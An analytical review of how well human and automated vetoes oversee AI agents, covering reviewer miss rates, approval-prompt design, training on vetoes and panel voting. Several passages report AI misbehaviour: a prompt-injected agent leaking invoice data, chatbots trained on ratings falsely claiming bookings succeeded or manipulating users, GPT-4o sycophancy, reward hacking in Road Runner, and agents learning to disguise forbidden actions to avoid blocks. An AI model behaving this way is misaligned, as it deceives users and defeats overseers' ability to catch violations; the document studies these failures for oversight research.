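The silent defect that people fixed most often was in a billing program that ignored refunds. Rerunning the example supplied with the task might not expose it. A participant had to read the relevant code or think of a suitable test, such as a charge followed by an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero. Across all the silent defects, participants went beyond the compulsory checks in 65 of 71 cases, but produced evidence that could reveal the defect in only 35. In five of those 35, they had the revealing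 result but didn't realise what it meant.

Participants seldom realized they had missed anything. In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained, they rated their confidence in the finished program at 4 or 5 out of 5. A developer therefore couldn't find the doubtful approvals by asking reviewers how sure they were.

### Harm that depends on facts outside the item

An instruction to open a panel and disconnect the red wire may be harmless, but it may kill someone if the panel belongs to high-voltage equipment. Peng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Unification Come at a Cost?*, use this example to explain why they judge each AI response twice. They assess "intrinsic" safety from the response alone, and "contextual" safety from the response together with the user's goal. Their benchmark, Uni-SafeBench, contains 2,939 malicious requests for AI models that handle both text and images.

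Three annotators with backgrounds in AI safety labelled a set of responses, both on the response alone and with the user's intent taken into account. Their agreement (average kappa) was 0.74 for the response alone and 0.85 with intent. The lower figure came mainly from malicious image edits, where kappa was only 0.63 for the edited image alone. If a user asks a model to make a person look injured, for instance, the change may be so slight that the picture shows little sign of the request.

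The comparison isn't quite fair, because the contextual labels had an extra category for refusals, which are probably easy to recognise. All the requests were malicious, so the benchmark can't show whether knowing a user's purpose makes annotators too suspicious of harmless pictures.

Approval prompts often leave out the fact the user needs to make the decision, too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyses 290 public reports of AI agents misusing their access to files, or of weaknesses that would let them. In 31 of the reports, users had to decide on a command without being able to tell what it would do to their files. For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code is in setup.py, which the prompt doesn't show. A user with a clear rule against deleting documents may have no way to tell that this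 command would break it.

People chose to publish these reports, so 31 in 290 is not an estimate of how often prompts conceal harm. Better prompts would also have made no difference where users had switched prompts off. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of the reports.

### Harm spread over permitted steps

Sometimes the missing fact is something the agent did earlier. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file. The agent then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient and the file's name looks innocuous, but sending the file would share the raw data, which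 the user prohibited.

Hossain and colleagues call this a "cumulative" violation. A reviewer can see a "local" violation, such as a payment to a forbidden recipient, from the proposed action and its details. Reviewing each action separately can catch local violations but not cumulative ones, because no single action contains the evidence of one.

The researchers asked 80 volunteers to approve or reject 12 proposed actions each, half of which were violations. Twenty of the volunteers saw only a short description of each action, as in a conventional approval prompt, and they approved 55% of the violations. Another 20 also saw the exact details of the action, the user's original instruction and a complete log of the agent's steps. They still approved 29 of 80 cumulative violations (36%) and 10 of 40 local ones (25%). This second group had all the facts on the screen but had to work out which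 log entries mattered.

Saunders and colleagues claim that an unskilled overseer can block a catastrophe if a last-minute correction would still prevent it. The leak meets this condition, because rejecting the email to the auditor would prevent it. But the overseer also has to know when to intervene, and in a cumulative violation the action that needs to be blocked looks like any other.

### Grave and obvious violations

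The harm a violation does doesn't determine how easily a reviewer notices it. Some of the worst violations are obvious, such as a command that openly erases a whole drive, but others are almost invisible. Both flaws that Braz and colleagues planted expose sensitive data, and according to their paper, the largest leak of that type affected 3 billion Yahoo accounts. Yet only one of the 33 reviewers without special instructions noticed that the code was logging passwords.

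Obvious failures may do less damage because people correct them in time. In two further tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues had the agent write code that visibly failed the automatic checks, and participants readily identified the problem. A billing program that passes its checks but ignores refunds can overcharge people for months, while one that fails them never reaches a customer.

In the file reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the user had noticed the harm, 83% noticed at once, 10% noticed later and 8% remained unaware. The unnoticed cases typically involved the silent theft of passwords or access keys, and security researchers rather than the victims reported them. Nobody can make a stolen key secret again, though users can often restore a deleted file.

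Counting violations hides differences in how much harm they do. In an invented example, 40 of 50 violations are obvious and do one unit of harm each, while the other 10 are hidden and do 20 units each. The reviewer catches 36 of the obvious ones and one of the hidden ones, which is 74% of the violations but only about 23% of the harm.

| | Violations | Missed | Total harm | Harm that gets through |
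|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 40 | 4 | 40 | 4 |
| Hidden | 10 | 9 | 200 | 180 |
| All | 50 | 13 | 240 | 184 |

The reviewer misses 26% of the violations, but those violations account for 77% of the harm. If the obvious violations were the serious ones, the share of harm missed would be smaller than the share of violations missed. Nobody has measured which pattern is more common in the work of AI systems. A low miss rate is therefore reassuring only if the reviewer also catches the most serious violations.

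Reviewers may take more care when they know the stakes are high. One participant in Dissanayake and colleagues' study said so, explaining that the tasks had felt unimportant. But this extra care protects people only when the danger is apparent before the review begins. A routine-looking installation or a small edit to a billing program gives reviewers no reason to take it. At best, human vetoes are reliable for harms that are obvious to the particular reviewer, which may not be the worst harms.

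### Showing the reviewer more

A defender of vetoes can answer that many violations are hidden only because the screen is badly designed. If a prompt leaves out a command's effects or the agent's earlier steps, developers can add them. Hossain and colleagues tested this by giving each group of 20 volunteers a different display. The last display contained the same facts as the full log, but showed their combined consequence in one place. In the invoice example, it showed that the attachment came from raw invoice data and that the agent proposed to send it to the auditor. The volunteer still had to decide whether this broke the user's instruction.

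| What the reviewer saw | Violations approved | Harmless actions approved | P(pass given violation) / P(pass given harmless) | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 0.60 | 16 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 0.48 | 23 s |
| Details, instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 0.37 | 39 s |
| The same facts with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 0.28 | 33 s |

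The ratio in the fourth column follows from the approval rates. If 0.5% of actions were violations, the chance that an approved action was a violation would fall from 0.30% with the short description to 0.14% with the stated consequence. Volunteers who saw more information also rejected more harmless actions, so part of the improvement may come from greater suspicion. But suspicion can't explain all of it, because in the bell-curve model used earlier for rare targets, the gap between harmless actions and violations widens from about 1.3 to 1.8 standard deviations, which means that these volunteers were also better at telling the two apart.

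Fuller information made the volunteers' approvals more reliable, but not their vetoes. With every display, volunteers were between five and six times as likely to veto a violation as a harmless action, so if only 0.5% of actions were violations, about 97 in every 100 vetoes would be mistaken.

Most of the gain came from providing the facts. Stating the consequence may have helped further, but the 95% credible interval for its effect runs from about 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. When violations depended on a chain of several earlier steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 with each display. Half the actions in the experiment were violations, so it did not test how well people catch rare ones. Users who face hundreds of mostly harmless prompts may not spend half a minute on each.

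The stated consequence must also be correct. It always was in the experiment, but in practice it would come from software that tracks the source of each file's contents. In a separate test, this software identified 107 of 120 violations. If reviewers approved 24.2% of these and all 13 that it missed, they would approve about 32% overall, no better than with the plain log. Assuming they would approve all 13 is pessimistic, since they could still read the log themselves.

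Software that can work out an action's consequence and compare it with the rule can also block the action without asking anyone. When Hossain and colleagues let it do so, one agent carried out a forbidden action in 6 of 120 malicious test runs, down from 52, and a second agent did so in 7, down from 58. Each agent also completed four fewer of its 120 harmless runs. The researchers suggest leaving decisions to people when the software lacks the evidence to decide.

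Another way to reveal a command's effects is to let it run but hold its changes for review. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate from the user's real files until the user accepts them. The user can see which files the agent changed or deleted instead of guessing from the command. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents that could see their own changes undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the agents mistook the harmful changes for part of the job. YoloFS still held those changes for the user to review, though a user might make the same mistake. Undoing a change can't take back stolen information that someone has already read, so YoloFS asks for permission before an agent opens sensitive files.

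More information helps least when the reviewer lacks the knowledge to interpret it. A moderator who doesn't know a coded term won't learn it from rereading the post, and the programmers who overlooked a revealing test result already had the evidence. More information can also make people more confident in wrong conclusions. Hossain and colleagues cite an experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and others in which a new display had this effect, although it also helped people find errors in an agent's work faster. An AI assistant might supply the missing knowledge, provided the reviewer can tell when the assistant is wrong.

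## What happens when a system is trained on its reviewers' vetoes

A system trained on its reviewers' vetoes may learn to follow the rule, in which case violations of every kind become rarer. But it may learn only to avoid whatever draws a veto, and then the violations that remain are the ones reviewers miss.

### A classifier that learned from a person's blocks

The Atari experiments by Saunders and colleagues produced both good and bad results. The researchers first chose an event in each of three games to count as a catastrophe. In Pong it was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen, in Space Invaders it was shooting one's own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner it was dying on the first level. Without oversight, the agent caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Training with oversight had three steps:

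1. For about 4.5 hours, one of the researchers watched every frame of a slowed-down game. Whenever the agent was about to cause a catastrophe, the researcher substituted a safe action and gave the agent a penalty.
2. The researchers used the record of what the person had and hadn't blocked to train an image classifier, the "Blocker", to make the same decisions.
3. The Blocker took over from the person, and the game ran at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours. The Blocker stayed on for good.

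In Pong and Space Invaders, no catastrophes occurred, and the agents still learned to play well. The Pong Blocker also stopped every catastrophe by other agents, including one that the researchers had rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. An incentive to break a rule does no damage if the veto catches every attempt.

Road Runner was harder. An agent that dies at exactly the right moment repeats part of the first level, where it earns more points than on the second, so the forbidden outcome raised its score. An early version of the Blocker kept deaths rare for a long time, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to run along the top edge of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote to kill it. This was presumably too different from the Blocker's training examples for it to catch, and deaths became almost as common as with no oversight.

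The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistaken labels in the 20,000 frames they had used to train the Blocker, then retrained it. This greatly reduced deaths but did not eliminate them. The rate fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001, compared with 0.005 for an agent with no oversight.

The classifier missed the violation, but the person would probably have recognised a death in the corner at once. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that training produces violations people can't see. But people are too slow to judge every output during training, so developers usually train on a model of their judgments, and that model can miss violations the people would catch. Even in a cartoon game with a very clear rule, the labels contained enough mistakes to be worth correcting.

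Saunders and colleagues also tested the veto as a training signal alone. After the period of human blocking, some agents received a large penalty for each catastrophe but were no longer blocked from causing one. They caused far fewer catastrophes than agents without oversight but never stopped causing them. In Pong, agents that had avoided the forbidden zone for a while forgot to avoid it as they continued learning, and had to cause another catastrophe to relearn this. This may be a weakness of the small networks used in 2017, but it is a reason not to remove the block once the training seems to have worked.

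### The labour that rare violations require

A classifier needs examples of violations, and somebody has to find them. Saunders and colleagues estimate the cost with a simple formula:

human time = time per label × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, a catastrophe meant moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen. The person took 0.8 seconds per observation, one observation in 166 was a catastrophe, and the Blocker, a classifier, needed 120 catastrophes to learn from. That comes to about 16,000 seconds, or a little over four hours. But the agent was a beginner that attempted catastrophes often. Once it had learned to avoid them, only about one observation in 100,000 was a catastrophe. If the rate had been that low from the start, collecting 120 examples would have taken 9.6 million seconds, or about 110 days of continuous watching.

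Successful training therefore makes further examples take longer to find. At 0.8 seconds per observation, the person would see a catastrophe about once every 22 hours, and the low-prevalence effect suggests they would miss a larger share of them.

One remedy Saunders and colleagues propose is to use agents that seek out catastrophes early in training, so that examples are plentiful. Another is to call the person only when the agent approaches unfamiliar or dangerous situations. This saves a lot of time, but the program that decides when to call must never miss a new kind of catastrophe.

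### Why a falling veto count can mislead

Bowkis and colleagues argue that training for human approval leaves the errors people are least likely to catch. Whether this holds depends on the task. When people judge a task well, the easiest way to look correct is often to be correct. But if their judgment is systematically flawed, an answer can look correct to them and still be wrong, and more training could make the remaining errors even harder to spot.

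Training on vetoes could discourage obvious violations while encouraging subtle ones, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that breaking a rule helps a system finish its task, which adds 3 points to its score, and that each veto subtracts 10. If reviewers catch 95% of obvious violations, an obvious violation changes the score by an average of 3 − 9.5 = −6.5 points. If they catch 20% of subtle ones, a subtle violation changes it by an average of 3 − 2 = +1 point.

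Doubling the penalty to 20 points would lower the average for a subtle violation to −1, so harsher penalties can help if reviewers catch some cases. They have no effect on violations that reviewers never catch. They also train the system more strongly against harmless outputs that reviewers veto by mistake.

Suppose a developer's system produces 1,000 outputs, including 80 obvious violations and 20 subtle ones. With the same catch rates, reviewers veto 76 of the obvious violations and 4 of the subtle ones, for a total of 80 vetoes and 20 misses. Training could change these numbers in several ways.

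| | Obvious violations | Subtle violations | Correct vetoes | Misses | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80 | 20 | 80 | 20 | 20% |
| Subtle violations replace obvious ones | 20 | 80 | 35 | 65 | 65% |
| Only obvious violations become rarer | 20 | 20 | 23 | 17 | 43% |
| Both kinds become rarer | 34 | 13 | 35 | 12 | 26% |

When subtle violations replace obvious ones, vetoes fall by more than half, but more than three times as many violations get through. A developer who saw only the veto count would take this for progress, because the count is the same when both kinds become rarer and only 12 violations get through.

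The miss rate can also overstate the danger. If only obvious violations become rarer, the miss rate more than doubles, even though slightly fewer violations get through. So errors can become concentrated among those that reviewers miss, as Bowkis and colleagues predict, without the system becoming more dangerous. The harm comes from an increase in the number of subtle violations. If four fifths of violations were subtle, training would have to cut the total from 100 to about 30 before fewer than 20 got through.

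Automated safety monitors have a similar weakness. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested seven monitors that check users' requests to a chatbot. All seven were better at catching harmful requests that the chatbot would have refused anyway than those it would have answered. The chatbot and the monitors both relied on how openly a request stated its aim. A monitor's overall catch rate therefore included many requests that the chatbot would have refused without it. Karne didn't train the chatbot against the monitors, so the result doesn't show that training changes the mix of violations. It does show that the violations left for a safeguard to catch can be the ones it catches least often.

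### Experiments on training for approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known evidence that training a model to earn approval can make people worse at reviewing its output. The researchers trained small language models on two tasks in this way, then asked people to judge outputs from before and after training without telling them which was which. In one task, the model answered a question about a long story and argued for its answer. The 35 evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right. In the other task, ten students experienced in programming had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests.

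For the questions, the researchers tried two training signals, one that imitated human verdicts on similar answers and one that imitated the preferences of people who compare chatbots online. For the programs, the signal was whether the code passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that people mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

| Task and training signal | Wrong verdicts, before → after | Wrong outputs approved, before → after |
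|---|---|---|
| Questions, verdicts on similar answers | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of outputs that evaluators approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after training, but the share that were correct hardly rose. In the first setting, the evaluators' verdicts became less accurate than coin tosses. The last column, on approvals of wrong outputs, matters most for vetoes. Wen and colleagues call these approvals false positives, but for a reviewer looking for faults they are misses. The trained models supported wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and wrote faulty programs that passed the evaluators' tests.

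Later work has put much of this in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the training had withheld crucial information. In the question task, the reward model never saw the story, so it could reward plausible arguments but not check them. The model in training saw only the beginning of the story, which in about 86% to 88% of cases didn't contain enough to determine the answer. Because it could hardly learn to answer correctly, it learned to be persuasive. The programming task had a milder version of the same flaw, with roughly a third of the problem descriptions cut short.

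Chandna and colleagues then reran one of the three settings, the questions with general preferences, using the full stories and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, while in the original set-up it stayed near 50%. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, the model did little better than guessing. They didn't repeat the human evaluations or rerun the other two settings. They accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was deliberate, because real evaluators also work without the full context.

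The original figures are therefore a poor guide to how ordinary training affects reviewers. They are more relevant to violations that reviewers lack the facts to detect, because a reward that doesn't depend on the truth can only reinforce what sounds true. The rerun suggests that when the facts are available, being right can be the easiest way for a system to earn approval.

An experiment with actual vetoes gave mixed results. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one scenario, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and got an error that the user couldn't see. Simulated users tended to give poor ratings when the chatbot admitted the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

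The researchers then added a second AI model that vetoed harmful conversations. In some versions they left vetoed conversations out of the training data, and in another they used them as examples of what not to do. Vetoes often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly best. In the booking scenario, the chatbot stopped lying about the booking and instead started talking users out of making one, for instance by asking whether they wanted to travel in such weather. This resembles the table row in which subtle violations replace obvious ones. However, both the users and the reviewers were AI models.

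Williams and colleagues also found that a chatbot could learn to behave badly only with the users who rewarded bad behavior, even when those users were 2% of all users. A reviewer who checked a random sample of its conversations would see almost nothing wrong.

A milder version of the problem has occurred in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why an update to the model GPT-4o led ChatGPT to flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. A thumbs-down usually identifies a real fault, but users seldom give one to a response for agreeing with them.

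Before launching the update, OpenAI tested it on a small group of users and looked at their ratings, among other measures. The results were good, as one might expect when the test includes the same kind of signal as the training. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway and withdrew it within days.

A signal becomes less useful for checking a system once developers have used it to train that system. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (Zhou and Tao, 2026) reports a coding task in which scores on such a signal were equally low in runs where the model seldom cheated and in runs where it nearly always did.

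### Whether lessons from clear violations carry over

The case for training on vetoes is that a system may learn to avoid violations its reviewers would miss. A chatbot penalised for open threats might also stop making veiled ones. But it might instead learn only to avoid threatening words. Clear cases can't show which lesson it has learned, because both rule out the same outputs.

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, an essay on whether developers should train models against the systems that read their written reasoning, gives some reason for optimism. It argues that training on an imperfect stand-in for good behaviour can still help produce good behaviour. Current language models, it points out, are fairly well behaved in some important ways even though developers train them partly on imperfect human judgments. This is less reassuring about violations that nobody has noticed.

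Karne measured a related kind of carry-over when training a monitor. At first the monitor caught 24% of the harmful requests that the chatbot would answer. Further training raised this to 42%, or to 98% when the training data also included rewordings of each request that stated the same aim with varying openness. So there was some carry-over, but examples of the subtler cases helped far more.

These examples did not require a reviewer to spot each subtle case, because every version made the same request and a label that was right for the plainest version was right for the others too. Developers could use this method wherever someone can rewrite an obvious violation as a subtle one. It would be less useful for a flaw in an engineering design, which may have no obvious version. The training also made the monitor flag more harmless text, which Karne could only partly correct. It taught a monitor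 to recognise violations, which is different from teaching a chatbot not to commit them.

Bowkis and colleagues consider carry-over from easy tasks one of the two leading hopes for training systems on work that people can't judge. Carry-over is difficult to check because someone has to judge the hard cases, and if reviewers could do that, developers would not need to rely on it. Bowkis and colleagues suggest studying tasks that experts can judge but other people can't. For vetoes, this would mean training a system on laypeople's vetoes and having experts count the violations before and after. If both obvious and subtle violations fell, premise 4 would seem much more likely to hold for that kind of task.

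### Using vetoes only to block

Developers can avoid much of this pressure by using vetoes to stop outputs without training on them. If the system in the table, before training, replaces each vetoed output with a new one until the reviewer passes it, 20 of every 920 passed outputs are violations, or about 2.2%, ignoring false alarms. This share stays the same however many times the system tries, because each new output comes from the same mix. A miss rate measured in advance remains valid, but it may not if the system learns from the vetoes.

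The calculation changes if a blocked agent keeps attempting the same violation in different ways. Suppose reviewers miss each attempt with a 20% probability, independently of the others. The chance that at least one attempt has succeeded is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, after three attempts and about 89% after ten. A block is therefore much more effective if it ends the task or brings in another person than if the agent can try again.

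Blocking can also influence learning without any explicit penalty. If an overseer blocks an agent's actions while it is still learning, a blocked action earns less reward than one that goes through, and the agent may adapt. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) proves that the outcome depends on the learning algorithm. Agents trained with algorithms that search directly for the behaviour that earns the most reward have an incentive to get around the overseer. They may favour actions that don't trigger a block, or steer towards situations with less oversight. Agents trained with other algorithms, such as Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, can end up behaving as if there were no overseer.

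For example, suppose a forbidden shortcut earns 10 points when it goes through and nothing when it is blocked, and the reviewer blocks it nine times in ten. A disguised version earns 8 points and the reviewer never notices it. The shortcut earns only 1 point on average, so an algorithm that maximises the reward it actually receives will choose the disguised version. With enough experience, Q-learning will instead value the shortcut at the full 10 points and keep proposing it openly, and the reviewer will keep blocking most attempts. Open proposals make the agent easier to oversee but no better behaved, and it would take the shortcut every time if the blocking stopped.

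Developers can also bring the pressure back by building ten versions of a system and releasing the one with the fewest vetoes, which may be the one whose violations are hardest to see. Choosing among ten versions exerts much weaker selection than millions of training steps, but in the same direction. Developers also bring the pressure back if they later use the record of blocked actions as training data.

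If vetoes are used only to block outputs, the system never improves. In the example, 20 violations get through in every 1,000 outputs for as long as the system runs, and reviewers must check all of its work. Training on vetoes could reduce this to 12 if both kinds of violation become rarer, or raise it to 65 if subtle violations replace obvious ones. If those were the only possible outcomes, training would reduce the expected number of missed violations only if the chance of the increase were below about 15%. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real odds for human vetoes.

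A compromise is to train on vetoes from one group of reviewers and use vetoes from another group only to measure the result. This would expose a system that had learned to exploit the habits of particular reviewers, or the flaws of a classifier that imitates them. It would not expose violations that both groups overlook.

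## Combining the verdicts of several reviewers

The simplest way to compensate for unreliable reviewers is to show each output to several of them, since one may catch what another misses. How much this helps depends on how many flags it takes to block an output and whether the reviewers tend to miss the same violations.

### Three ways to count flags

An any-one rule requires only one flag for a veto. A majority rule requires flags from more than half of the reviewers. A set-number rule requires a number of flags fixed in advance, such as two from a panel of five reviewers.

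Suppose each reviewer misses 30% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of harmless outputs. Suppose also that their mistakes are independent, so that one reviewer's miss says nothing about whether another will miss the same violation. Under the any-one rule, a violation gets through only if everyone misses it. For n reviewers with miss rate m and false-alarm rate f:

group miss rate = mⁿ

group false-alarm rate = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

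Three reviewers therefore miss 0.3³, or 2.7%, of violations, and wrongly veto 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%, of harmless outputs.

A majority of three misses a violation when at least two of them miss it:

group miss rate = 3m²(1 − m) + m³

This comes to 21.6%. The same formula with f in place of m gives a false-alarm rate of 0.7%.

For a set-number rule that requires k flags from n reviewers, the chance of a veto is the sum, for every j from k to n, of

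C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j reviewers out of n, and p is the chance that one reviewer flags the output (70% for a violation and 5% for a harmless output). The table shows the results of applying these rules to 10,000 outputs, of which 50 are violations.

| Rule | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Correct vetoes | Mistaken vetoes | P(pass given violation) / P(pass given harmless) |
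|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 30% | 5% | 35 | 498 | 0.32 |
| Any one of three | 2.7% | 14.3% | 49 | 1,419 | 0.03 |
| Majority of three | 21.6% | 0.7% | 39 | 72 | 0.22 |
| Two of five | 3.1% | 2.3% | 48 | 225 | 0.03 |

The any-one rule, which vetoes an action if any of three reviewers flags it, catches nearly all violations but makes about 29 mistaken vetoes for every correct one. Compared with a single reviewer, the majority rule removes most of the mistaken vetoes but only some of the misses. Requiring two flags out of five misses almost as few violations as the any-one rule and makes less than a sixth as many mistaken vetoes, but it takes five reviews instead of three.

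Two reviews are enough for a majority of three when they agree. In the breast-screening programme that Chen and Howe took as their model, two radiologists read each image and a third reads it only if the first two disagree. At the error rates above, the third reviewer would see about one output in ten.

### When voting makes reviewers worse

The testers of Claude Code approved 86.4% of the dangerous commands they saw. If three reviewers with that approval rate voted independently, the majority would approve 95% of such commands. Letting any one reviewer veto a command would do better, but would still let through about 64%.

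The reason comes from a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes it as applying to a majority vote between two options, with assumptions about the voters' competence and independence. A larger group is more likely to be right if each voter is right more than half the time, and more likely to be wrong if each is right less than half the time. So a majority vote reduces misses only if each reviewer catches more than half of the violations.

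Overall accuracy is the wrong measure to use in this condition. Suppose 0.5% of commands are dangerous and the testers wrongly block 3% of harmless ones. They are then right about 97% of all commands, which seems more than accurate enough. Yet a majority vote among a very large number of testers would approve every command, making it right 99.5% of the time while catching no violations.

Marshall, Kurvers and colleagues (2019) analyse this mistake in *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems*, a theoretical study of how people and other organisms make decisions in groups. They show that a large enough group will get nearly everything right if the share of flags it requires lies between two rates:

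false-alarm rate < required share of flags < share of violations that one reviewer catches

For the testers, the share of reviewers required to flag a command before it is blocked would need to be between 3% and 13.6%. If 100 independent people reviewed each command and eight flags were enough to block it, they would miss about 3% of dangerous commands and wrongly block about 1% of harmless ones. Having 100 people check each command is impractical, but the example shows that even poor reviewers' flags contain useful information that a majority vote discards.

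Marshall and colleagues find that groups should usually require fewer than half of the votes to flag something when it is rare or when false alarms are harmful. Both conditions make a sensible individual reluctant to flag. Both also hold for most approval prompts, so if several people review an agent's actions, they probably shouldn't need a majority to flag one.

The result depends on independence, as Condorcet's does. In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that the famous conclusion that huge groups are infallible rests on unjustified premises, but they accept the more modest conclusion that larger groups are more reliable.

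### Violations that everyone misses

Suppose that each reviewer still misses 30% of violations, but that 10% of violations are ones that every reviewer misses. Each reviewer then misses 22.2% of the rest, and the any-one rule gives:

group miss rate = 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.222ⁿ

When one veto is enough to flag a violation, a shared blind spot raises the share of violations that three reviewers miss from 2.7% to about 11%, and no number of reviewers can bring that share below 10%. Under majority rule, the share hardly changes (21.4% instead of 21.6%).

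*Errors in visual search* (2024), by Li, Hulleman and Wolfe, offers a way to measure such a blind spot. They had people search for a letter T among L's and showed every picture twice. If misses are random, the share of targets missed both times should equal the two miss rates multiplied together. If some targets are simply unfindable, the share will be higher. With P1 and P2 for the two miss rates and P12 for the share missed both times, the unfindable share is:

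d = (P12 − P1 × P2) / (1 − P1 − P2 + P12)

In the example above, two reviewers would each miss 30% of violations and both miss 14.4%, and the formula duly returns 10%.

Li and colleagues tested each person twice. When the letters were white on plain grey, almost all the misses were random. When some letters were faint and the background was noisy, people tended to miss the same faint letters again. The study did not compare different people, but a letter that is hard for one person to see is probably hard for others too. If this carries over to reviewing, a second reviewer is most useful for catching plainly visible violations that the first overlooked, and least useful for catching hidden ones.

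Shared blind spots are hard to detect from disagreement alone. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) gives the example of two readers with error rates of 10% and 5%. If their errors are independent, they make the same error on 0.5% of items, and disagreement would expose 90% of the better reader's errors. If the other reader makes all of the better reader's errors too, they make the same error on 5% of items, and disagreement would expose none of the better reader's errors.

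AI reviewers have this problem badly. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI models labelled 1,000 items, and all nine were wrong on 51 of them, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. *SynthAVE* (2026) gives the formula for how many independent votes a panel is worth, where ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

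Its own panel of 21 AI judges had an error correlation of 0.36, making it equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. Adding more judges at that correlation could raise this to at most 1/0.36, or about 2.8. Errors were more closely correlated between judges built on the same family of models (0.53) than between judges from different families (0.34), so adding a judge from a new family helps more than adding another version from a family already on the panel.

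The errors of a person and an AI system may overlap less. In the Claude Code experiment, 110 dangerous commands got past both the tester and the classifier, compared with about 100 if their errors had been independent. The testers added little to the classifier because they caught few dangerous commands, not because they had the same blind spots.

### How much a second person adds

In the laboratory, two people inspecting the same images can miss targets almost independently of each other. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (2024), Cymek had people search simulated mammograms for a letter E, which appeared in 10% of the images. People who worked alone found 39.8% of the targets. Two independent people with that rate would together have found about 64%. Pairs whose members couldn't see each other's marks found 70.9%, but their members also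 happened to find somewhat more individually than the people who worked alone. At the members' own rates, independent pairs would have found about 73%. Pairs also raised nearly twice as many false alarms, though these were rare.

Cymek looked for "social loafing", in which people make less effort because somebody else is doing the same job, and found no sign of it when the pairs worked blind. In a further experiment, the second inspector saw marks from an apparently excellent first inspector, and spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for people in the first position. But these second inspectors didn't find significantly fewer targets than people working alone, even after the first inspector's marks stopped appearing. Cymek's earlier research, in which people had other tasks at the same time, did find a large drop in effort. People who approve an agent's actions while doing their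 own work are closer to that situation.

Real screening shows more overlap. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) covers 99,013 Dutch mammograms. Two radiologists read each one without knowing the other's opinion, and either could recall the woman for further tests, so this was an any-one rule.

| | Cancers found, of 866 | Share missed | False alarms |
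|---|---|---|---|
| First reader | 616 | 29% | 2,312 |
| Either reader | 698 | 19% | 2,842 |
| Either reader, if errors were independent | about 794 | about 8% | about 4,570 |

The last row assumes that the second reader was as accurate as the first. On the same assumption, Li and colleagues' formula implies that neither reader could have detected about 18% of the cancers, so a third reader would hardly have helped. Some of these cancers were found only between screenings and may not have been visible on the mammogram. The readers were also not fully independent, because both could see whether the person who took the images would have recalled the woman. They shared some false alarms too, so the second reading added fewer new ones.

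Chen and Howe used different voting rules for the two procedures when they compared double screening with a single reader who also searched images with planted targets. Under double screening, a target counted as found if two of three people reported it. In the single-reader procedure, one person searched each image, one reviewer checked what the searcher had flagged, and a second reviewer checked what the first had rejected. A target counted as found if either reviewer agreed with the searcher, so the reviewers could not recover a target that the searcher had missed.

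The procedure with planted targets led to more hits, but false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%, in the experiment with blurred discs that resembled tumours. Most participants were students without medical training, so the experiments are better evidence about the two procedures than about radiologists. They suggest that a second reader may help mainly by filtering out false alarms.

*Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making* found that pooling radiologists' judgments, by any of three methods, increased the number of cancers detected and reduced false alarms. The pooled verdicts were better than those of the best radiologist in the group. Larger groups did better, but the gains levelled off at about nine radiologists.

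### A field experiment on labelling rare events

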